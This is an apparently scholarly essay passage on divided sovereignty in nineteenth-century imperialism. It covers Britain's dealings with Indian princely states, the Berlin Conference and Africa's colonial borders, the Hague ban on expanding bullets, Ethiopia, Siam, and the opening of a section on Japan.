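The East India Company usually gained control over a princely state through a subsidiary alliance. The ruler let the Company station troops under British officers in his lands and paid for them with a yearly subsidy or by ceding territory. He also dismissed other Europeans from his service, conducted his diplomacy only through the Company, and received a British Resident at his court. In return, the Company promised to defend him. If he fell behind on the subsidy, the Company could demand land instead, which left him with less revenue.

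Rivalry with France gave the Company a strong reason to make these treaties. In 1798 it required the Nizam of Hyderabad to disband about 14,000 soldiers under French officers. When France recovered its Indian trading posts in the Treaty of Paris of 1814, it promised not to fortify them and to keep only enough troops for police work. The promise supports the weaker causal claim, because an agreement between European powers took away an ally that Indian rulers had used against Britain. But the agreement came late. France had sent no large force to help an Indian ruler since the 1780s, and by 1814 the British had already defeated most of the rulers who might have asked for one.

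The alliance also protected a ruler from his own subjects. Thomas Munro, a Company officer who later governed Madras, argued in 1817 that Indians had usually removed a bad ruler by palace coup or rebellion, and that British troops now prevented both. The British therefore shared responsibility for the misrule they later cited as their reason for intervening.

By the late nineteenth century, Britain and the ruler of a large state usually divided the powers of government like this:

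| Power | What the prince kept | What Britain took or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relations | Nothing, even with neighbouring princes | All diplomacy |
| War and defence | A limited force of his own | Defence, and a say in the size of his force |
| Courts | Justice over most people in the state | Most trials of European British subjects, and often jurisdiction over railway land |
| Taxes and laws | His own taxes and laws | Tribute or a subsidy from many states, and pressure to adopt British Indian rules |
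| Succession | An heir by family custom or adoption | Approval of each heir, and supervision of the government while he was a child |
| Misrule | No agreed definition to rely on | A right to intervene, and to decide when |

According to *The State Practice of India and the Development of International Law*, external sovereignty belonged to Britain, while Britain and the rulers shared internal sovereignty. Most of the later disputes were about internal sovereignty.

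A treaty could oblige an Indian ruler to govern well. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh, in northern India, promised the Company an administration that would make his subjects prosperous and secure. In 1856 the Company deposed one of his successors and annexed Awadh, on the ground that its rulers had broken this promise. The next year Awadh became a centre of the great revolt against British rule, and many officials blamed the revolt on the zeal of reformers. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, it promised to respect the princes' treaties and said it wanted no more territory. It now needed a legal description of rulers whose states it did not intend to annex but whom it did not intend to treat as equals.

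### Maine's minute on Kathiawar

Henry Maine gave the description while settling an administrative problem. The rulers of Kathiawar had paid tribute to the sultans of Delhi, the Mughals and the Marathas before the Company acquired the right to it in 1820. The Company took over criminal justice there in the 1830s, yet in 1858 its directors still insisted that Kathiawar was not British territory. Officials then proposed moving jurisdiction over the state of Bhavnagar from the British Indian authorities at Ahmedabad to the political agent, Britain's representative in Kathiawar. The Finance Department asked whether Kathiawar was British or foreign. If it was British, legislation could make the change, but if it was foreign, the government would be handing territory to another sovereign and would need a treaty.

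The government of Bombay decided unanimously that Kathiawar was British. Its governor, Bartle Frere, thought the Kathiawar chiefs' rights too small to count as sovereignty. Maine, the legal member of the viceroy's council, disagreed in a minute of 22 March 1864. He defined sovereignty as an "assemblage of separate powers or privileges", such as the rights to make war, to administer justice and to legislate. (He called it a "bundle" in later lectures.) He argued that international law had never prevented one party from holding some of these powers while another held the rest. Independence, however, was indivisible, because a ruler had to hold all of them to be independent. Maine concluded that India had one independent sovereign, the British government, and many sovereign rulers who were not independent.

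Maine held that who had which power was a question of fact, to be settled separately for each state. He thought officials should look first at the treaties and then, where these did not settle the matter, at how the two sides had behaved. In Kathiawar he found that the chiefs had some civil and criminal jurisdiction, the right to coin money and, above all, immunity from foreign laws, and he concluded that Kathiawar was foreign territory. The viceroy agreed that British laws did not apply there, and the secretary of state in London recognized the region's "modified form of sovereignty". But Maine also approved of British interference to improve the chiefs' administration, as long as it left their immunity from foreign laws intact.

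In 1864 this test helped the chiefs, since the British had never legislated for them. Over time, though, it favoured whichever side could change existing practice. If a Resident chose a prince's minister and the prince could not stop him, the next Resident could cite the appointment as evidence that the British already held that power.

In Kathiawar, meanwhile, the political agent Richard Keatinge sorted the states into seven classes, supposedly according to their progress, with a further group of chiefs who had no jurisdiction. A ruler of the first class could try any case that did not involve a European British subject, while one of the seventh class had very limited criminal powers and no civil ones. Rulers argued for more jurisdiction, and the British claimed the power to remove it for bad government. Keatinge's classes worked like the standard of civilization on a small scale, with particular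 powers attached to each grade.

### Precedents the princes could not read

Maine's successors turned his test of fact into general rules. Charles Aitchison, who became the government's foreign secretary, published the treaties, each with a history before it, and argued that officials should interpret them in light of how the relationship had developed. Charles Lewis Tupper then compiled *Indian Political Practice* (1895), four volumes of past disputes and the principles he drew from them. His main source was "usage", meaning what the government had actually done.

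Tupper's method let officials use one state's concession against all the others, even those whose treaties gave them better terms. The princes could not check his reading of the cases, because the collection was confidential. When their lawyers asked for copies in 1928, the government refused.

Historians disagree about how far law governed this system. Lauren Benton's *From International Law to Imperial Constitutions* (2008) examines what she calls quasi-sovereignty, the condition of rulers who exercised sovereign powers under an empire's authority. In her view, the princely states were "anomalous legal spaces", where imperial law applied differently or sometimes not at all. Saksena thinks the doctrine of divisible sovereignty drew the British and the princes deeper into legal argument. The government's treatment of Baroda in 1875 and Manipur in 1891 gives some support to both views.

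### The removal of the ruler of Baroda

Malhar Rao became the Gaekwar, or ruler, of Baroda in western India in 1870. In 1873 a British commission heard his subjects' complaints of extortion and cruelty, and the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, gave him until the end of 1875 to reform. Malhar Rao was quarrelling with the Resident, Robert Phayre, and asked Northbrook to replace him. A week later, in November 1874, Phayre reported that someone had put arsenic and diamond dust in his sherbet. The government replaced Phayre, but in January 1875 it arrested Malhar Rao on suspicion of ordering the poisoning.

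Because Baroda was not part of British India, an ordinary British court could not simply try Malhar Rao. Northbrook appointed a commission to hear the evidence and advise the government. Its members were three Britons, the rulers of Gwalior and Jaipur, and Dinkar Rao, a respected Indian statesman. An English barrister defended Malhar Rao and cross-examined the witnesses. The three British members found him guilty, but none of the three Indian members thought the charge had been proved.

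The government deposed him anyway, in April 1875. It cited his notorious misconduct, gross misgovernment and inability to carry out reforms rather than the poisoning charge, although he still had eight months left to make them. Northbrook did not annex Baroda. With his approval, the previous ruler's widow adopted Sayajirao, a boy of twelve from a distant branch of the family, and an experienced minister, T. Madhava Rao, governed until the boy came of age.

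Legal procedure gave Malhar Rao a public hearing, and the divided result made it awkward to remove him as a poisoner. But it could not save his throne, because the government could switch to a charge that it alone would judge. The Holy Roman Empire had also deposed rulers after complaints from their lands, but its princes helped to make its laws and choose its judges, while the two princes on Northbrook's commission could only give advice.

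### Manipur and the denial of international law

Manipur, a small kingdom on the Burmese frontier, had long been a British ally and paid no tribute. In September 1890 Prince Tikendrajit led a palace revolt that drove out the maharaja and put another brother, Kulachandra, in power. The government of India decided to recognize Kulachandra but remove Tikendrajit from the country.

James Quinton, the chief commissioner of Assam, arrived in March 1891 with about 400 soldiers. He planned to arrest Tikendrajit at a durbar, a formal assembly that the prince would be expected to attend. According to an account in the Imphal Times, a Manipur newspaper, the military preparations around the British residency made Tikendrajit suspicious, so he pleaded illness and stayed away. At dawn on 24 March Quinton's troops attacked the Kangla, the palace fort, but the attack failed. Quinton and four other officers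 then went to negotiate, and Manipuris killed them.

British troops occupied the capital in April, and special courts convicted Tikendrajit and Kulachandra of waging war against the Queen. Their counsel, Manomohan Ghose, argued that Manipur was a sovereign state whose people owed the Queen no allegiance and so could not have rebelled against her. The viceroy refused to let counsel appear before him. A member of Parliament asked which precedent or law allowed this refusal. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1891 vol 354 c1866* records a minister's answer that the government of India was "not tied by precedent, ordinance, or statute" in dealing with the princes. The British hanged Tikendrajit on 13 August and exiled Kulachandra for life.

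On 21 August the government published a resolution on the case, declaring that the principles of international law had no bearing on relations between the government of India and the native states under the Queen's suzerainty, because British supremacy implied the states' subordination. This position was harsher than that of Maine, who had written that international rules applied to Kathiawar "in some sense". Treating Manipur as a foreign state would have let Tikendrajit say that he had defended himself against foreign troops, while treating it as British territory would have left no separate state to preserve. The resolution avoided both problems by giving him a subject's duty to obey without making Manipur part of British India.

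Benton's account fits Manipur better than Saksena's does. In June the government denied that precedent bound it, and in August it laid down a general rule that officials could cite against every other prince. Even after that, the British disagreed among themselves about the states' legal status. William Lee-Warner, a senior political official, still maintained that the states could claim some protection under international law, while John Westlake, a leading international lawyer, thought that their relationship with Britain had become a matter of imperial constitutional law.

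Again the government preserved the state. It treated the throne as forfeit, granted it to Churachand, a boy of six from another branch of the royal family, and imposed a yearly tribute. British officers ran Manipur while he was a minor. In 1892 they abolished slavery and the system of compulsory labour, which benefited many Manipuris. But in 1904 a British official ordered men to fetch timber to rebuild an official residence that had burnt down, and thousands of women protested in the capital against the return of forced labour.

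### How the princes argued back

Princes and their ministers also made legal arguments, but in the nineteenth century they mostly rejected Maine's doctrine. Like European states, they claimed that sovereignty was indivisible and territorial. In 1868 a court in Travancore, at the southern tip of India, convicted John Liddell, a British commercial agent, of theft. Liddell objected that a British proclamation of 1867 had given such cases to the High Court at Madras. Madhava Rao, Travancore's chief minister, replied with passages from Vattel and Wheaton. He argued that a nation had absolute jurisdiction within its territory unless it consented to an exception, and that Travancore had never consented. J. D. Mayne, a former legal adviser to the Madras government, supported him, writing that Parliament could no more take powers from a court in Travancore than from the courts of France.

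Most of the Madras council accepted Travancore's claim, and Maine himself conceded it in theory. But in 1871 the government of India ruled that no native state could try a European British subject under its own laws and procedure. It cited the extraterritoriality that Christian states exercised in Muslim and "heathen" countries. Madhava Rao had found an 1837 government statement to the contrary, so officials answered that later legislation had changed the position. Travancore protested again and in 1874 won a compromise that allowed European judges in its own courts to try such cases. Liddell served his full sentence. Tupper later included the case in his collection as a precedent against other states.

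The British often left Americans and non-British Europeans to the princes' courts, under supervision, but claimed the right to try Indians who worked for the Crown in the states, such as postal and railway staff. Keene's distinction between civilized and uncivilized peoples would predict the reverse. Ideas about civilization therefore do not fully explain how the British divided jurisdiction with the princes. The British also wanted control over their own personnel and over services that crossed state borders.

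Baroda's dispute over telegraphs shows that delay could win a prince limited concessions. In 1883 the government of India asked Baroda to apply the Indian Telegraph Act to a line beside a railway in its territory. The chief minister, Kazi Shahabuddin, answered that British Indian laws had no force in Baroda. His government drafted its own telegraph law, and a later minister offered to give Britain control only of lines connected to the wider network. The government of India rejected both and blocked new lines until Baroda gave way. In 1893 Baroda accepted the Act for all connected lines and for isolated ones that charged the public. Its courts kept jurisdiction over telegraph offences, except those involving European British subjects, but the British gained another precedent for applying their laws in princely states.

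These ministers defended their states against Britain while also strengthening their own governments. Madhava Rao built schools and public works, introduced examinations for government jobs and reformed the finances, partly because a well-run state gave the British less excuse to intervene. The same reforms took power from local nobles and gave officials more control over people's lives. A prince who claimed absolute sovereignty was not claiming any rights for his subjects.

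In the 1920s, as politicians began to discuss an Indian federation, the princes adopted the British doctrine that sovereignty was divisible. Saksena's *Sovereignty, International Law, and the Princely States of Colonial South Asia* (2023) traces this change. According to Pillai's review of the book, the princes argued that a state's consent determined which powers it had given up, while British officials held that imperial interests did. Maine's doctrine could support either position because it explained how two governments might share sovereignty but gave no one the authority to settle their disagreements.

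### Who decided where the line fell

The princes could not take Britain to an independent court. In September 1925 the Nizam of Hyderabad asked for a commission to examine his claim to Berar, a province under British administration. The viceroy, Lord Reading, refused the following March and told him that no Indian ruler could negotiate with Britain on an equal footing. According to the foreword to Panikkar's 1927 book on the states, even the Political Department, which managed relations with them, had no precise idea of their status. This vagueness did the department little harm because it usually made the final decision.

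In December 1927 the British government appointed the Indian States Committee to report on the relationship between the paramount power and the princely states. Its terms of reference covered rights arising from treaties and from "usage, sufferance and other causes", so what a prince had tolerated could count against him. The princes hoped for a definition of paramountcy that would limit British power, but the committee declined to give one and concluded that "paramountcy must remain paramount" (Indian States Committee, 1929).

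British courts seldom helped either. When the Company annexed Tanjore, in southern India, for lack of a male heir, it also took the late ruler's private property, and his widow, Kamachee, sued. The Company's lawyers insisted that he had been a full sovereign, though his power had hardly extended beyond his fort, because a seizure by one sovereign from another is an "act of state", which ordinary courts cannot review. The Supreme Court at Madras ruled for the widow, but in 1859 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision. Keene describes the protection of private property as typical of the colonial order, but in this case Britain recognized a ruler's sovereignty to defeat a claim to private property.

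Sovereign status could protect a ruling prince from legal action in England. In 1912 an Englishman tried to bring Sayajirao of Baroda, who had been installed as a boy in 1875, into a divorce case in London. The judge held that the court had no power over him, citing Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel for the rule that the weaker party to an unequal alliance remains sovereign. The judge also relied on a certificate of Sayajirao's sovereignty from the India Office, part of the government that supervised him.

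The division did restrain Britain from annexing states. After 1858 Britain kept nearly all of them in existence, including Baroda and Manipur, where it had both a pretext for annexation and the troops to carry it out. It even gave back Mysore, whose government the Company had taken over in 1831. The paper *Law of Nations Theory and the Native Sovereignty Debates* describes how the deposed ruler and British reformers contested the seizure. In 1881 the government returned the state to his adopted heir, on conditions that included British approval for important changes in its laws.

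But this restraint also suited Britain. The princes paid for their own administrations and often for British troops, while a small staff of political officers supervised them. Annexation had helped cause a war in 1857, and several loyal princes had helped Britain win it. The British therefore had good reason to leave a prince on his throne even if they felt no obligation to him. They showed much less restraint over particular powers, such as control of telegraphs or the trial of Europeans, which they could take without provoking a revolt. Law mattered most to a state like Travancore, which had capable lawyers and a good reputation with the British. Legal arguments could delay or reduce a loss of power, but seldom prevented one the government insisted on.

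Britain also decided when the arrangement would end. The Indian Independence Act of 1947 ended British supremacy over the states, along with Britain's treaties with their rulers and obligations to them. The princes legally recovered the powers they had given up but lost the protection they had received in return. Nearly all the states soon joined India or Pakistan.

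## The Berlin Conference and the partition of Africa

Britain could settle most questions about the Indian princes alone, because after 1815 no European rival was strong enough in India to interfere. In Africa, several European governments wanted territory at the same time, and in 1884 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for taking it.

The immediate quarrel was over the mouth of the Congo, which France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium all wanted. Leopold was acting for himself through a private organization, the International Association of the Congo, whose agents had collected treaties from hundreds of chiefs. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists the fourteen states that took part, none of them African. They included the United States, the Ottoman Empire and countries such as Denmark that had no plans for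 African colonies.

### What the powers promised one another

The conference's main product was a treaty, the General Act, which The World and Japan Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* reproduces in full. Its first five articles set up a free-trade zone across central Africa, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Ships of every nation could use the ports and rivers, imports would be duty-free for at least twenty years, and no power could grant a trade monopoly. Foreigners could own property and practise their professions.

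The powers also tried to keep European wars out of this zone. Under Article 10, a government with territory there could declare it neutral, and the others would respect its neutrality. If such a government went to war, the others promised under Article 11 to try to persuade both sides not to fight there. Article 10's stated purpose was to secure trade and "to encourage, by the maintenance of peace, the development of civilization". Keene treats peace among European states and the civilizing of other peoples as separate purposes, but here the powers presented peace among themselves as a means of civilizing Africans.

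The Berlin Act's neutrality provisions failed in 1914 because neutrality was optional and the main belligerents did not want it. In the East African campaign they went on to fight, around 100,000 African porters died in British service alone, most of them from disease.

The powers agreed on two rules for new claims on the African coast. Article 34 required a power that took land or set up a protectorate there to notify the other signatories, so that they could make their own claims. Article 35 required it to establish enough authority in the regions it occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, free trade. According to a paper laid before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, these rules would prevent future rivalry.

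The conference's rules on occupation were weak. They covered only the coasts, and Article 35 did not mention protectorates. British lawyers had insisted on leaving protectorates out because a government could claim one by controlling a ruler's foreign relations, without the expense of administering his country. The American delegate, John Kasson, proposed that a valid occupation should also require the free consent of the inhabitants. The conference recorded his proposal but did not adopt it.

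The Act did require consent in one case: free trade would apply to an independent state in the eastern part of the zone only if that state approved. This protected Portugal in Mozambique and the sultan of Zanzibar, who claimed much of the East African coast and had no delegate in Berlin. The day after the conference closed, the German emperor declared a protectorate over mainland territory that the sultan, Barghash, regarded as his own. Barghash looked to Britain, whose consul had advised him for years. But the British government needed German support over Egypt, so it told the consul to urge him to give in. Barghash did so in August, when German warships anchored off his palace. In 1886 Britain and Germany divided the interior between them and left him some islands and a coastal strip ten miles deep.

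Britain's refusal to help Barghash is direct evidence for the weaker causal claim about restraint among strong states.

### The promise to improve Africans' condition

In Article 6 the powers promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition, and to help suppress slavery and especially the slave trade. They also guaranteed Africans freedom of conscience. In 1878 the great powers had imposed religious conditions on the Balkan states without accepting them for themselves. At the Berlin Conference they accepted the obligation for any of them that ruled in the region.

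But nobody could enforce Article 6. The Act contained no test of improvement and required no reports. It provided for an international commission to manage navigation on the Congo and to supervise the Act's principles wherever no power yet ruled, but the powers never set this commission up. Its complaints procedure would have been of little use to most Africans anyway, because anyone wronged by one of its agents was to apply to his own country's consul, and peoples whom the powers did not recognize as states had no consuls.

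Leopold's rule shows how little the promise meant in practice. During the conference, most participants recognized his Association as a state, and it became the Congo Free State. He declared all "vacant" land state property, including the forests where villagers hunted and gathered, and from 1891 he reserved the rubber and ivory on it for the state and favoured companies. Officials and company agents took hostages, flogged and killed to force villagers to collect rubber. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, but historians' estimates of the population loss run into the millions.

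Agreement among the powers had made this possible. Leopold had no great army or navy, and he held a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium largely because France, Britain and Germany each preferred him to one of the others. His critics later used the same agreement against him. In 1903 the British government complained to the other signatories that his state was breaking the Act's provisions on trade and on the treatment of Africans, but few of them showed any interest. Britain then published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, which helped start an international campaign, and in 1908 Belgium took the colony away from its king, who had ruled it for 23 years.

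### Who drew Africa's borders

The Berlin Conference outlined only the Congo Free State, and the powers later revised most of that outline, although many people believe that European statesmen drew Africa's borders there, mostly with a ruler. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2025) tests this belief by dating all 107 borders on the colonial map of about 1960. Half did not exist in any form until 1891 or later, and half did not reach their final form until 1908 or later.

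| Year | Borders first formed | Borders in final form | Interior claimed by Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| 1895 | 55% | 25% | 58% |
| 1902 | 70% | 36% | 90% |

"Interior" here means land more than 300 kilometres from the coast. A claim on a map could also come many years before any official arrived.

In the years between, the powers used treaties with African rulers to settle competing claims without fighting. A power that held a valid treaty with a ruler could claim everything he governed. British agents signed about one treaty a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, but averaged 59 a year from 1884 to 1893. A negotiator who could show that a kingdom reached a certain river gained the land up to it, so Europeans questioned rulers and interpreters about old frontiers. The rulers had their own reasons to exaggerate the extent of their domains.

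Paine and his co-authors tested this account in two ways. They divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and mapped 46 African states that had existed before colonial rule. Colonial borders were more likely to run through squares on the edge of these states and less likely to run through squares wholly inside them. They also read the diplomatic history of each of the 107 borders and found that older political frontiers had directly affected 66. In 47 cases, the frontier was that of an African state. Of all the borders, 63 percent mainly followed rivers, lakes or other water features, and 37 percent were mainly straight lines, mostly in deserts.

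Rwanda's border with the Congo Free State, for example, was originally a line of longitude. In the mid-1890s the Germans learned that the kingdom extended west of this line and pressed for a border along Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river. Paine and colleagues point out that Germany was defending its own claim when it defended Rwanda's frontier.

The coding of the 107 borders depends partly on judgement about when a frontier "directly affected" a negotiation. The test with the squares avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. African influence also had narrow limits. A king might keep his country undivided, but he was usually helping to decide which European government would control all of it. Peoples without a central ruler had even less influence. Britain's treaties kept the major Yoruba states together in Nigeria, while France gained part of the wider Yoruba region, which had no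 single ruler. According to the African Economic History Network's *African Borders*, many of the colonial states were artificial, in the sense that nothing like them had existed before, even though the borders between them followed local features.

These treaties fit Keene's account of divided sovereignty well. In the newer ones, African rulers gave up control of their external affairs but on paper kept much of their other authority. The treaties fit less well with Lorimer's treatise, which put "savage" peoples outside the law of nations. Diplomats needed African rulers to be sovereign, because a chief without sovereignty could not sign any of it away. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch and English companies had similarly used islanders' signatures against each other.

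### A limit on bullets

The first Hague peace conference, in 1899, produced a rule with a similar double standard. In the 1890s European armies adopted small bullets with a hard metal jacket, which often left a clean wound. British officers on India's north-west frontier complained that these bullets did not stop a charging man. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, therefore made a bullet with its soft lead core exposed at the tip, so that it spread on impact. Abbenhuis (2026), in *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, connects the outcry over this "dum-dum" bullet to the jacketed bullets' reputation as humane.

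In Dipublico's *Declaration IV,3 concerning Expanding Bullets*, the parties agreed not to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, but only in wars with one another. The ban would also lapse if a state outside the agreement joined either side. European governments had decided whom to invite to the conference that adopted the declaration, and no African government attended, so a signatory could go on shooting Africans with expanding bullets. Siam, Persia, China and Japan did attend, so the rule would have protected Siamese soldiers in a war with France.

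Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, defended the bullet with an argument about colonial war. He told the conference that a wounded European soldier goes to the rear for treatment, while a "savage" keeps coming after two or three hits and may cut off the head of the man who shot him. A Russian delegate answered that it was wrong to distinguish between savage and civilized enemies. The Spectator reported that only Ardagh and the American delegate opposed the ban when the conference voted on 22 June.

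Ardagh's argument cannot fully explain Britain's refusal, because the declaration would have left Britain free to use the bullet in nearly all its colonial wars. Britain also wanted the option of using it against Europeans, and an army that might have to move from India to a European front would have found it awkward to keep two kinds of ammunition.

Some people in Britain also rejected the distinction. In June 1899, Francis Channing, a member of Parliament, asked the government to consider giving up the bullet against "semi-civilised or savage people" as well as against the states at The Hague (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 June 1899 vol 72 cc300-2*). Britain accepted the declaration in August 1907 (FCDO, 1907). According to *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003), the ban has since become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. A rule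 that strong states made for themselves thus came to protect other people too, but only after most of the colonial conquests were over.

### Schmitt on limited war and open land

The General Act and the bullet declaration both show that the powers restrained themselves toward one another while allowing themselves more freedom to act in Africa. This supports reading Keene's thesis as a claim that the two orders coexisted, but it does not show whether the restraint caused the conquest.

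Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950) that European states could limit their wars with one another only because they had open land overseas, where they could take territory and fight without the rules that applied at home. He traced this arrangement to the "amity lines" drawn in the Atlantic in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. By tacit agreement, violence between European crews beyond these lines did not break the peace in Europe. Schmitt saw the Berlin Conference as the last time Europeans took land as a group. He thought the old order was already dissolving there, because the powers had begun to treat African soil as ordinary state territory.

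If Schmitt is right, European wars should have been most limited while there was plenty of land to take overseas, and should have become worse as it ran out. Europeans had claimed nine-tenths of the African interior by 1902, twelve years before the First World War began. That timing fits the second prediction, but alliances, an arms race and Balkan nationalism also explain the war. The Thirty Years' War is evidence against the first prediction, because it devastated central Europe while most of North America was still open to European conquest. Schmitt also had a political reason to admire the old European order. He had written in support of German expansion, and he was later contrasting that order with the Allies' treatment of aggressive war as a crime.

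His view would be better supported by evidence that statesmen deliberately encouraged rivals to expand overseas to protect the peace in Europe. Bismarck did this. After Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, he encouraged the French to seek compensation in Tunisia, which they occupied in 1881. This eased the quarrel between France and Germany but started one between France and Italy, which had also wanted Tunisia. The next year Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in an alliance against France.

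### Elias, Linklater and civilized self-restraint

The sociologist Norbert Elias described a "civilizing process" in which European states gradually took control of violence within their borders, while people learned, first at court and then more widely, to control their tempers, manners and use of force. Linklater (2016), in *The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics*, argues that Elias left out the empires. In Linklater's account, Europeans were already looking outward while this process was under way at home, and they came to think of themselves as civilized partly by comparing themselves, in travel books, atlases and pictures of supposed savages, with the peoples they were conquering. He treats state-building, overseas empire and the society of states as parts of one long development.

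On this account, the same process could have produced both peace in Europe and conquest abroad, so neither had to cause the other. Unlike Schmitt's account, it also explains why Europeans who thought of themselves as civilized sometimes objected to cruelty in the colonies. Linklater mentions the widespread condemnation of Leopold's Congo, and Channing's question about bullets is a smaller example.

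This breadth makes the argument hard to test, since both colonial massacres and protests against them seem to support it. A better test would compare colonizing countries or periods. If the civilizing process mattered, a society whose people had become more sensitive to violence at home should have limited colonial violence sooner than others, even where it faced no rival or revolt. Elias also gives little support to the idea that self-restraint at home produced restraint between governments. According to the abstract of *International Society and the Civilizing Process* (2011), he thought Europeans' sense of being civilized had little effect on how they treated one another or the rest of the world.

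### Fashoda and the danger of colonial rivalry

Many European statesmen feared that empire would drag them into war. They came closest to it at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived in July with around 150 men to claim the area for France, after a march of about two years from the Atlantic coast. General Herbert Kitchener, who had just destroyed the army of the Mahdist state that ruled the Sudan, came up the river in September with gunboats and a much larger force. The two officers were polite and waited for instructions. Newspapers in London and Paris demanded firmness, and both navies prepared for war.

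In November France ordered Marchand to leave. Its navy was weaker than Britain's, the Dreyfus affair had divided the country, and it could not risk facing Germany without allies. In March 1899 the two governments drew a line between their possessions along the watershed of the Nile and the Congo. In 1904 they settled their other colonial disputes. France stopped obstructing Britain in Egypt, and Britain accepted French predominance in Morocco. Germany objected twice to the arrangement in Morocco, and in 1911 it gave way in exchange for part of the French Congo, much as the powers had compensated one another with pieces of Poland.

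Fashoda shows that colonial rivalry could endanger peace, but the alliances of the First World War suggest that it was not the main threat to Europe. Britain's worst colonial disputes were with France and Russia, and it fought the war as their ally. This fits the colonial peace that Goettlich found among the European empires, which usually had something to exchange with one another, often something that belonged to other people.

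In this kind of bargain, making peace and taking land were the same act, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other. A more useful way to learn whether restraint made conquest easier is to compare one ruler's situation when his powerful neighbours were competing with his situation when they had agreed.

Samori Touré built a large state in the upper Niger region of West Africa, bought modern rifles through the British port of Freetown, and fought the French for years. In 1890 he signed a treaty with a British envoy, but London refused to ratify it because it had already accepted France's notice, under Article 34 of the Berlin Act, of a protectorate over him. Britain might not have fought for him anyway, but the notification procedure gave it a reason to stay out. The French captured him in 1898.

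Competition could be just as harmful. British treaty-making with African rulers sped up when rivals appeared, and states often took territory because they feared someone else would. Kitchener invaded the Sudan partly to keep the French off the Nile. At Omdurman his army killed more than 10,000 Mahdists and lost 48 men. Rivalry seems to have sped up the claims, which agreements then made safer to enforce.

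### Ethiopia

Rivalry did help Ethiopia. In 1889 its ruler, Menelik II, signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Italian text required him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text let him do so if he wished. Italy notified the other powers that it had a protectorate, citing Article 34 of the Berlin Act, and most of them did not object. In 1891 Menelik wrote to the European governments to set out his borders and warn that he would not stand by while distant powers divided Africa. He renounced the treaty in 1893.

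Meanwhile, Menelik was buying arms. The powers had agreed at Brussels in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa, ostensibly to fight the slave trade. Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, treats the Brussels Act as an early example of humanitarian arms control. The restrictions could have disarmed Menelik, but Italy, claiming to speak for Ethiopia, had brought the country into the agreement, which gave it a legal right to import weapons. Italy had supplied thousands of rifles while it thought of Menelik as a client. France, which did not want Italy on the upper Nile, let many more through its port at Djibouti, and Russia also helped.

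On 1 March 1896 Menelik's army of about 100,000 met an Italian force of some 17,000 at Adwa and killed about 6,000 of them. That October Italy recognized Ethiopia's full independence, though it kept its coastal colony of Eritrea.

European rivalry only partly explains Menelik's victory. He had persuaded nobles from most of the country to fight together, and the Italian commander advanced at night with poor maps, and his columns lost touch with one another. Samori had modern rifles too, but he had less time, fewer people and no recognized government willing to support him. Menelik's rifles would have achieved little without an organized state, but he would have found it much harder to win if the powers had kept their agreement on arms.

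Less than two weeks after Adwa, the British cabinet ordered the advance into the Sudan, partly to relieve pressure on the Italians. Menelik used imported rifles to conquer his southern neighbours, including the kingdom of Kaffa in 1897, and many people there lost their land and had to work for his soldiers. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy promised to respect Ethiopia's territory, but they also set out which regions interested each of them in case the country collapsed. They informed Menelik only after consulting one another.

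### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya to the west and south and French Indochina to the east. Its rulers tried early to meet European standards. Linklater describes a mission to Queen Victoria in 1857–8 whose members had trained in court etiquette. They startled onlookers by crawling to the throne, as they would have at home, and later wrote an eight-page letter apologizing and asking for further instruction. Siam had already accepted British consular courts and a low limit on its import duties in a treaty of 1855.

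The rivalry between Britain and France protected only part of Siam. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the Chao Phraya River to Bangkok, and France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British support, but Britain advised him to accept. Britain then began to worry about sharing a long border with France. In January 1896 the two powers agreed not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin in central Siam without each other's consent.

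This promise was an agreement between the rivals, although historians often credit Siam's survival to their rivalry. It worked in Siam's favour because each power wanted to keep the other out more than it wanted the land, and because Siam's government could keep order there and protect foreign trade. The promise covered only the centre of the country, and Siam gave up more territory to France in 1904 and 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In the later settlements, Siam regained some jurisdiction over foreign powers' Asian subjects, but consular courts lasted in some form until the 1930s.

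An agreement among strong states could protect a weaker one if each had a reason to preserve it. Zanzibar and Samori lacked this protection because Britain could give up their claims without losing much.

Siam's survival was also a mixed blessing for the peoples it ruled. Chulalongkorn replaced local rulers with officials from Bangkok, partly so that no European power could claim that an outlying province was really independent. One of these rulers, the sultan of Patani in the Malay south, appealed to the British governor in Singapore in 1901. The governor was sympathetic, but the British government wanted a stable Siam between its territory and France's, and refused to intervene. The next year the Siamese government deposed and imprisoned the sultan.

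## Japan, from unequal treaties to empire

Japan accepted foreign consular courts in 1858, three years after Siam. It was free of them by 1899, decades before Siam, and by then it had a colony of its own. Japan is therefore the best case for studying whether a people whom Europeans ranked below themselves could become their equals, and what that people learned in the process.

### A test without a list

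Suzuki (2005), in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, sets out the usual requirements of the standard of civilization, using a list the political scientist Gerrit Gong compiled in the 1980s. A civilized state protected the lives, rights and property of foreigners. It had an organized government able to run and defend the country, obeyed international law, and exchanged diplomats with other states. It also followed the accepted practices of civilized society, a requirement so open-ended that a government could meet all the others and still fall short of the standard.

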